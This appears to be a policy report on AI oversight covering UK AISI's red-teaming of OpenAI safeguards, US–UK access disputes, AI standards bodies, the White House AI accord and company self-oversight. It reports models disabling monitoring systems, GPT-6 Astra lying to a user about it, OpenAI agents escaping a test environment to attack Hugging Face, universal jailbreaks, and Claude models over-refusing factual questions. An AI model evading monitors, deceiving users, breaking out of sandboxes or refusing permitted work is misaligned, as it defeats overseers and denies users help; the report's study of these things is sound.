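From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in prototypes and then through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers models without some of their guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

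Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find "universal" attacks, which work on many different harmful requests, but developing them now required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who tried the same thing.

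OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include, although NIST and the AI Security Institute both pointed readers to it and to a similar account by Anthropic. There is little reason to doubt the fixes, but OpenAI could easily agree to them because they protected its customers and did not require it to withdraw a product. The arrangement would face a much harder test if an institute found a model too dangerous to release.

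### The dispute over British access

A developer's consent may not be enough for UK AISI to test a model, as US export controls showed in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cited the reversal as evidence of a volatile policy.

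CAISI had little to do with the ban. It seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but by Transformer's account the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders. The White House had already shown its control over the institute in April, when it removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. UK AISI is better connected to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

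In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The underlying order asks companies to let the US government preview powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check what it asked of companies.

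That month UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to certain American organisations. De Zoete added that UK AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

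On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems inconsistent with such a policy unless US authorities had already finished testing the model.

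A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week arguing that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety worldwide. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The White House had made a request and, as far as the reports show, issued no legal order. Anthropic appears to have complied anyway. It had good reason to, because the same government had used export controls against it three months earlier.

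On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the announcement did not settle whether the institute had those two companies' newest models. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation, but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

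*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is short but long enough to miss a release. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were already public when the news broke, and if UK AISI had not received them by then, the reversal came too late for it to test them before release. The institute also had nobody to appeal to. In 2025 its agreement with OpenAI had let it study the company's unreleased safeguards, but a year later it could not insist on seeing a new model or getting an explanation.

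The American institute has since moved closer to the office that made the request. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the president's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Their findings may get more attention at the White House than they did in June, but it may also become harder to tell a technical judgement about a model from a political one.

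### How institutes work together

Institutes can share methods even when they cannot share a model. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, according to the think tank CEPA. It is now called the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results.

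This work could spare developers the overlapping and confusing tests that CEPA warns they will face if every government sets its own standards. Common tools help to prevent that, and several institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, free software that UK AISI wrote for running evaluations.

UK AISI and CAISI share research and testing under a memorandum of understanding, and they worked together on the 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The White House made its request despite the memorandum.

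Other institutes had seen the danger in June. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant US government information, before Washington restricts another model. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, warned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

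Britain had started looking for more partners before then. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She insisted that this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

The agreement with Canada followed on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. It renews a 2024 partnership and has three parts, set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries will work on compatible security standards. They will share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels for sensitive reports. Their institutes will also regularly compare what they know about new capabilities, risks and test methods.

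The partnership is weaker on testing. The governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and announced no new right to see a company's models. Warnings sent through intelligence channels could still be valuable, because if one institute finds a dangerous ability in a model the other has never seen, the other's government can at least prepare for it.

On 30 November, Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risk. For now, though, Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent.

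### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is the work that CAISI and UK AISI did with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI took a day to fix the flaws that CAISI found, whereas the European Commission waited weeks for written answers about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also built test versions of its safeguards for UK AISI and changed them as results came in. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, as the EU's now does, but it is much harder to compel engineers to discuss their system's weaknesses every week. Engineers are likely to be franker if they expect a finding to lead to a repair rather than a fine.

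Trust also matters because a company that hands over a model without safeguards depends on the institute to keep it secure. UK AISI has had to improve its security too, and in October it described recent security changes to its evaluations.

Voluntary agreements can also adapt quickly. NIST drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, whereas a statute that prescribed particular tests could be out of date within months.

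By October, however, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, was asking whether the British institute was still fit for purpose. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave the fullest answer on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It called UK AISI's work invaluable, but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. The September dispute had just demonstrated the lack of guaranteed access. The lack of guaranteed action is probably the most serious problem, because a company has the strongest reason to ignore an institute that thinks its product is unsafe.

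American critics make a similar point. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observed that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. The comparison is a good argument for giving someone outside the company the power to refuse a release, but it is less helpful for deciding when to refuse, because tests for frontier models are far less settled than those for aircraft.

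The committee wants Parliament to create a separate regulator and keep UK AISI as the technical adviser. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating the two bodies might preserve the frank meetings between testers and engineers. But companies might share less with UK AISI, knowing that its evidence could reach the regulator. It is too early to say how much less, because the EU has had enforcement powers over these models for only four months.

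In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833. Britain has the reverse problem with AI, because the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no law that lets them demand a model. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

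Proposals in Congress are more modest. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would make CAISI harder for an administration to sideline. A broader draft bill would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier developers to have one, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should also rely less on early access. For example, it could help British testing companies meet a recognised standard, or develop ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would keep the institute useful if its access were interrupted again, but it would not replace the missed tests.

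A British law on access would have limits too. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Britain could give these companies a reason to cooperate by barring them from selling untested models to British customers. But if the US government banned the export of an American company's model, as it did in June, the company would have to comply, and UK AISI still could not test the model.

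## What do standards bodies do, and who writes the standards?

A regulator with the power to block a model's release would still need a reliable way to decide which models to block, and standards bodies could supply one. By late 2026 they had written a good deal about how AI companies should organise their work, but very little about how to test a frontier model.

### How a standard gains force

Much of the international work happens in a committee called SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it up in 2017, according to *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025). Each country can have one member in ISO, either a public or a private body. These members send experts to working groups, which write a draft, collect comments and revise the text until nobody has a serious objection. Standards bodies call this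 consensus, although it doesn't require everyone to agree. The national members then vote, and ISO publishes the standard, usually charging for copies.

Companies don't have to follow a published standard. The standard starts to matter for oversight when customers demand it, a law refers to it, or an auditor certifies that a company meets it. To get a certificate, a company hires an audit firm, which reads the company's documents, interviews its staff and samples its records. A national accreditation body checks that the audit firm is competent. The auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate, but it cannot fine the company or take its product off the market.

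The EU gives some standards legal force. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard for a particular law. Experts draft the standard, then open it to a "public enquiry", in which anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards body (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The national members then normally hold a final vote.

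The Commission then compares the finished text with the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The legal presumption of conformity takes effect only after this publication, for the parts of the law that the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that companies can assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. A company could therefore decide that its hiring software meets the standards and sell it across the EU without outside inspection.

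### Checking the company or checking the model

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, and correct problems. The standard doesn't set a minimum score for models.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might catch the failure if the developer had skipped its own risk assessment, or if nobody had the authority to act on the result. But if the developer had run a weak test, recorded a pass and had the right manager sign it, the auditor could find everything in order.

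A test standard specifies what to ask the model, how to score the answers and what counts as a pass. The chatbot would fail a test that included questions about nerve agents, however tidy the developer's records were. But the standard would miss dangers that its writers hadn't thought of. It also wouldn't show whether the developer had tested the next version, or what staff were doing with a different model inside the company.

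AILuminate is one of the closest things to a test standard for general chatbots. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, released the first full version in December 2024. It had 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons, defamation and self-harm. MLCommons kept half the prompts secret for the official test so developers could not train their models on them. AI models judged the answers, and each chatbot got one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

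Of these grades, only "excellent" had a fixed threshold, of fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand. The others were relative. A chatbot graded "good", for example, gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a set of reference models. Relative grades help buyers compare products, but they don't show that any of the products is safe enough. The first version also used single prompts, so it could not show what an agent would do with tools and several hours to work. MLCommons has since added a test of how well models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts written to defeat their safeguards), but no test of this type would have revealed that OpenAI's agents could escape and attack Hugging Face.

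An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks that it manages risk in an orderly way, which doesn't rule out a bad mistake. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification, and its models still broke into outside systems during tests. The certificate has some value, but customers and regulators shouldn't read it as a judgement about a model.

### The European committee and its deadlines

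CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is unusually large, with more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission asked the two organisations for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed both of its deadlines, which *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) gives as December 2024 for releasing drafts for public comment and 30 April 2025 for a final report.

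Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards on Substack, blames the tight timetable, the need for consensus in such a varied group, and the novelty of the task. The Commission wanted standards in some areas that had no established practice. For example, the Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

The European Commission also found problems in the committee's drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had objected to the level of detail in the requirements and to the way the standards fitted together.

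JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 either. Article 17 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable because it defined "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk broadly means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still treat the job applicants its software rejects unfairly.

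In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. The two bodies also shortened the procedure, making the public enquiry the final step. The law firm CMS reported that critics thought a smaller drafting group would weaken consensus, and that some of the committee's own drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. These concerns were reasonable, but the slower procedure had already failed to produce the standards on time.

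The law's high-risk rules were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement. Systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the delay, along with late official guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

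JTC 21 was therefore only partly to blame, but the episode exposed a weakness in the European system. Although standards are voluntary, their absence helped delay binding rules for hiring software by 16 months. Even with the new date, companies will have only 11 months to comply if the committee publishes a standard on the last day of 2026. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and concluded that companies would need at least 12 months.

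Only one standard had completed the whole process by the start of December 2026. EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission has since published its reference in the Official Journal. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that companies that follow the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17.

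CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". The standard gives companies a concrete way to organise their documentation and control a system throughout its life, but it is a management standard, and the same limitation would apply in the case of the nerve-agent chatbot as with ISO/IEC 42001.

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, listed 18 documents the committee had published and 35 in progress. The published standards included one on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, but those on risk management and trustworthiness were still in development. Work on these more central standards has been slow. The drafters of the risk management standard finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness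 Newsletter* (2026).

On 6 October 2026, the European Commission proposed a general reform of European standard-setting. It would cut the average time it takes to develop a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years before the proposal.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part.

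| Background | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, usually one from each. The largest multinationals had more. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google.

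A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so place people in several delegations. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and express similar views, then discovering that they all had the same line manager. Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a working group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

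In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had a majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics, and cited a survey begun by the committee in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

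The two counts may be compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory identified fewer than half of the committee's members, and it grouped consultants with industry. If those consultants called themselves independents in the survey, company employees would be a minority in both counts. But the counts still wouldn't show who has the most influence, because consultants don't have to say publicly which clients they represent.

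The Commission's main defence is that industry has the knowledge. It told the Ombudsman that the committee could not work under the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, since these would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good reason to include companies, because their engineers know which tests are practical and where they fail. But engineering knowledge doesn't determine how much bias in hiring software is acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards would involve such discretionary choices.

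The need for expertise also doesn't justify so much secrecy. Consultants could name their clients and still contribute the same technical knowledge. The Commission argued that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that drafts have no legal effect until it publishes a reference to the final standard. The second argument makes legal sense, but by the time the reference is published, the committee has already made the choices that outsiders might want to dispute.

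Groups other than large companies also help write the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all the working groups and helped write EN 18286. The EU gives these organisations and the trade union confederation ETUC some money, but not much. ETUC gets an average of about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not just AI.

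The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious international standard to adopt, is better evidence against capture. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said that global companies wanted European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. The Commission can reject any finished standard in the same way, but it cannot rewrite the technical content, and a rejection would further delay rules that are already late. Large companies therefore have a good chance of shaping the text, while the Commission's veto is strongest against clear legal defects.

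The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions that the Commission doesn't have to adopt.

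### How far standards cover frontier models

JTC 21's work for the AI Act covers high-risk systems. The Commission's request does not cover the duties of developers of general-purpose models, who can rely on the Code of Practice while no harmonised standard exists. The July 2026 regulation confirms that following a code does not create a presumption of conformity. A company selling hiring software can therefore get more legal certainty from a standard than OpenAI or Google can from the Code.

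Security standards are further along. In January 2026, ETSI, a third European standards body, published EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, including generative models. Its 13 principles cover a system from secure design to the end of its life and address threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in material that a model reads, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). A frontier developer could use the standard now, but it targets systems intended for operational use, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. It also isn't one of the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act. The Commission left ETSI out of that request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence in ETSI.

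In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that use it. Some state laws give such documents more weight. Texas offers companies some protection from liability if they substantially follow the supplement or a similar framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, though few such standards exist for catastrophic risks.

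NIST has also begun work on agents. In January 2026, it asked companies for advice on securing them. The next month, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote standards and open protocols that would let agents work together securely. NIST also proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Standards of this kind could help a company trace an attack to a particular agent and cut off its access, but they would not show whether the underlying model was safe to use as an agent.

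The frontier developers have promised to set joint standards of their own, and there is no agreed standard yet for the outside evaluators who examine them. Government institutes could help fill these gaps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal by Kristina Fort that the institutes give technical advice to their countries' ISO members. Fort argues that the institutes could develop standards faster than the ISO and IEC committee, though others might see them as less legitimate authors.

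JTC 21's problem will be worse for any committee that writes a standard for frontier models, because few people have the right experience and many of them work for the companies that the standard would cover. The committee would need their help, which is a strong reason to publish their names and employers from the start.

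## How do AI companies oversee themselves and one another?

No standards body has written a full test for frontier models, so developers mostly decide for themselves how to test a model and what counts as a pass. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have other people check their work, though most of those people would be employees or directors of the same companies.

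### Four layers on one page

The text of the accord fills a single page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" have four layers of controls and audits, which The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in ways nobody intended.
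2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks and public companies have used arrangements like this for years, but a bank that ignores its auditors also has to answer to a regulator. The accord has no penalties, named auditors or set testing method, and it assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

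Four chief executives of AI developers signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. So did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD and two executives from Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Of the companies that did not sign, Microsoft and Amazon are the most important because both develop advanced models of their own.

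Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reports that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a text, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Rival companies that have to agree on a document within about a week are unlikely to make it very demanding.

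Under the voluntary accord on AI standards, each company finds its own auditor, and the companies' only joint promise is to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and Musk called it "grading each other's homework" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*), but neither description fits the accord's text.

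The promise of outside auditors was still a real change for the administration. Its officials had distrusted the groups best able to do this work, partly because many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who was at the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026).

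The accord had no timetable at first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but they don't settle who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026) raised this gap in *Schellman CEO* by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is a good one. As the accord stands, a company could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model and still claim to have met its commitment.

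### Controls, and the colleagues who check them

The day before the accord, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because its own tests showed that the model did not meet its safety standards, The Korea Times reported. This internal control worked without any outsider forcing the company to act. But because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and announced the result, others cannot easily judge how far the model fell short, or whether the models already on sale would have passed.

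A control can also fail because the model interferes with it. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about what it had done, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These cases are a good reason for a separate team to test the monitoring itself, as the second layer of the accord requires.

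Anthropic has published a detailed example of internal checking. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report. Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR, an outside group, which let readers compare the two.

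The weak point is that internal reviewers work for the company whose argument they are reviewing. The pilot also covered models that were already in use, so a critical review would not have delayed a launch. Reviewers will find it harder to be strict when a launch is a week away.

A company can also reorganise the people who check it. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks. It moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role within a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time. It then divided the team's work among several groups and put governance under a Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms.

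OpenAI said that rotation balances experience with fresh perspectives. That may be true, and rotation could also stop one person from becoming too comfortable with the product teams. But someone who expects to need another job in the company next year has a reason not to make enemies by opposing a release.

### Boards and Anthropic's trust

A board, unlike a checking team, can replace the chief executive. But directors usually answer to shareholders, who may lose money when a company delays a model. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to deal with this problem. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Directors therefore have less reason to fear that investors will vote them out for delaying a profitable model.

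The trust's main power is to choose directors, so it influences a particular model release only indirectly. Trustees who disliked a decision could appoint different directors, but probably not before the model was public. According to Fortune, Anthropic's filing to go public also gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could weaken it.

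Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust "genuinely innovative" but think Anthropic could do more. They want overseers who can make binding decisions, choose their own members and keep their funding when the company dislikes a decision. They also want standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient, and published rulings with a public response from the company. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its content decisions, so they are recommending a design much like their own. Their demand for published rulings is still useful here, because the trust can elect a director without the public learning what anyone concluded about a model.

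Board committees are likely to be weaker in companies that a founder controls. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its committee's directors will need his support to keep their seats. The review committee that OpenAI's agreement with California requires did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A committee can only act on what it hears, so it depends on staff who are willing to report bad news.

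### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees.

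Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

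OpenAI replied that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also promised to go ahead with its plans for outside assessors.

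Later that month, The Hans India reported that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about a feature of its Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The company asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and security officers allegedly found that some chats on the messaging app Signal were set to delete themselves. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings at the same hour. Korbak said he was told that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". All three deny being the source of the leak, and OpenAI has not publicly described what it calls a "pattern of misconduct".

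In both accounts, contact with outsiders was part of the dispute, but they differ over whether it broke a real rule or gave OpenAI a pretext. The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle this, because they are a common privacy measure as well as a good way to hide a leak. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, and attributes this to OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in this case. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot legally publish.

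Whoever was right, the dismissal may make other employees less open with evaluators. An evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from talking to staff, and staff now know that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR without publicly explaining what he did wrong. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Whistleblower laws give limited help when the employer gives a different reason for the dismissal.

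The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would be an easy way to act on them. They would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would know what was confidential, and they would let employees speak freely about everything else.

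### Rivals test each other's models

A competitor's employees know how to test an AI model and can criticise it without risking dismissal. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. The testers used the ordinary developer interfaces, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not block the tests.

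| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming |
| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models, or better | Claude models were as good as OpenAI's best, or slightly better, at keeping hidden instructions secret |
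| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

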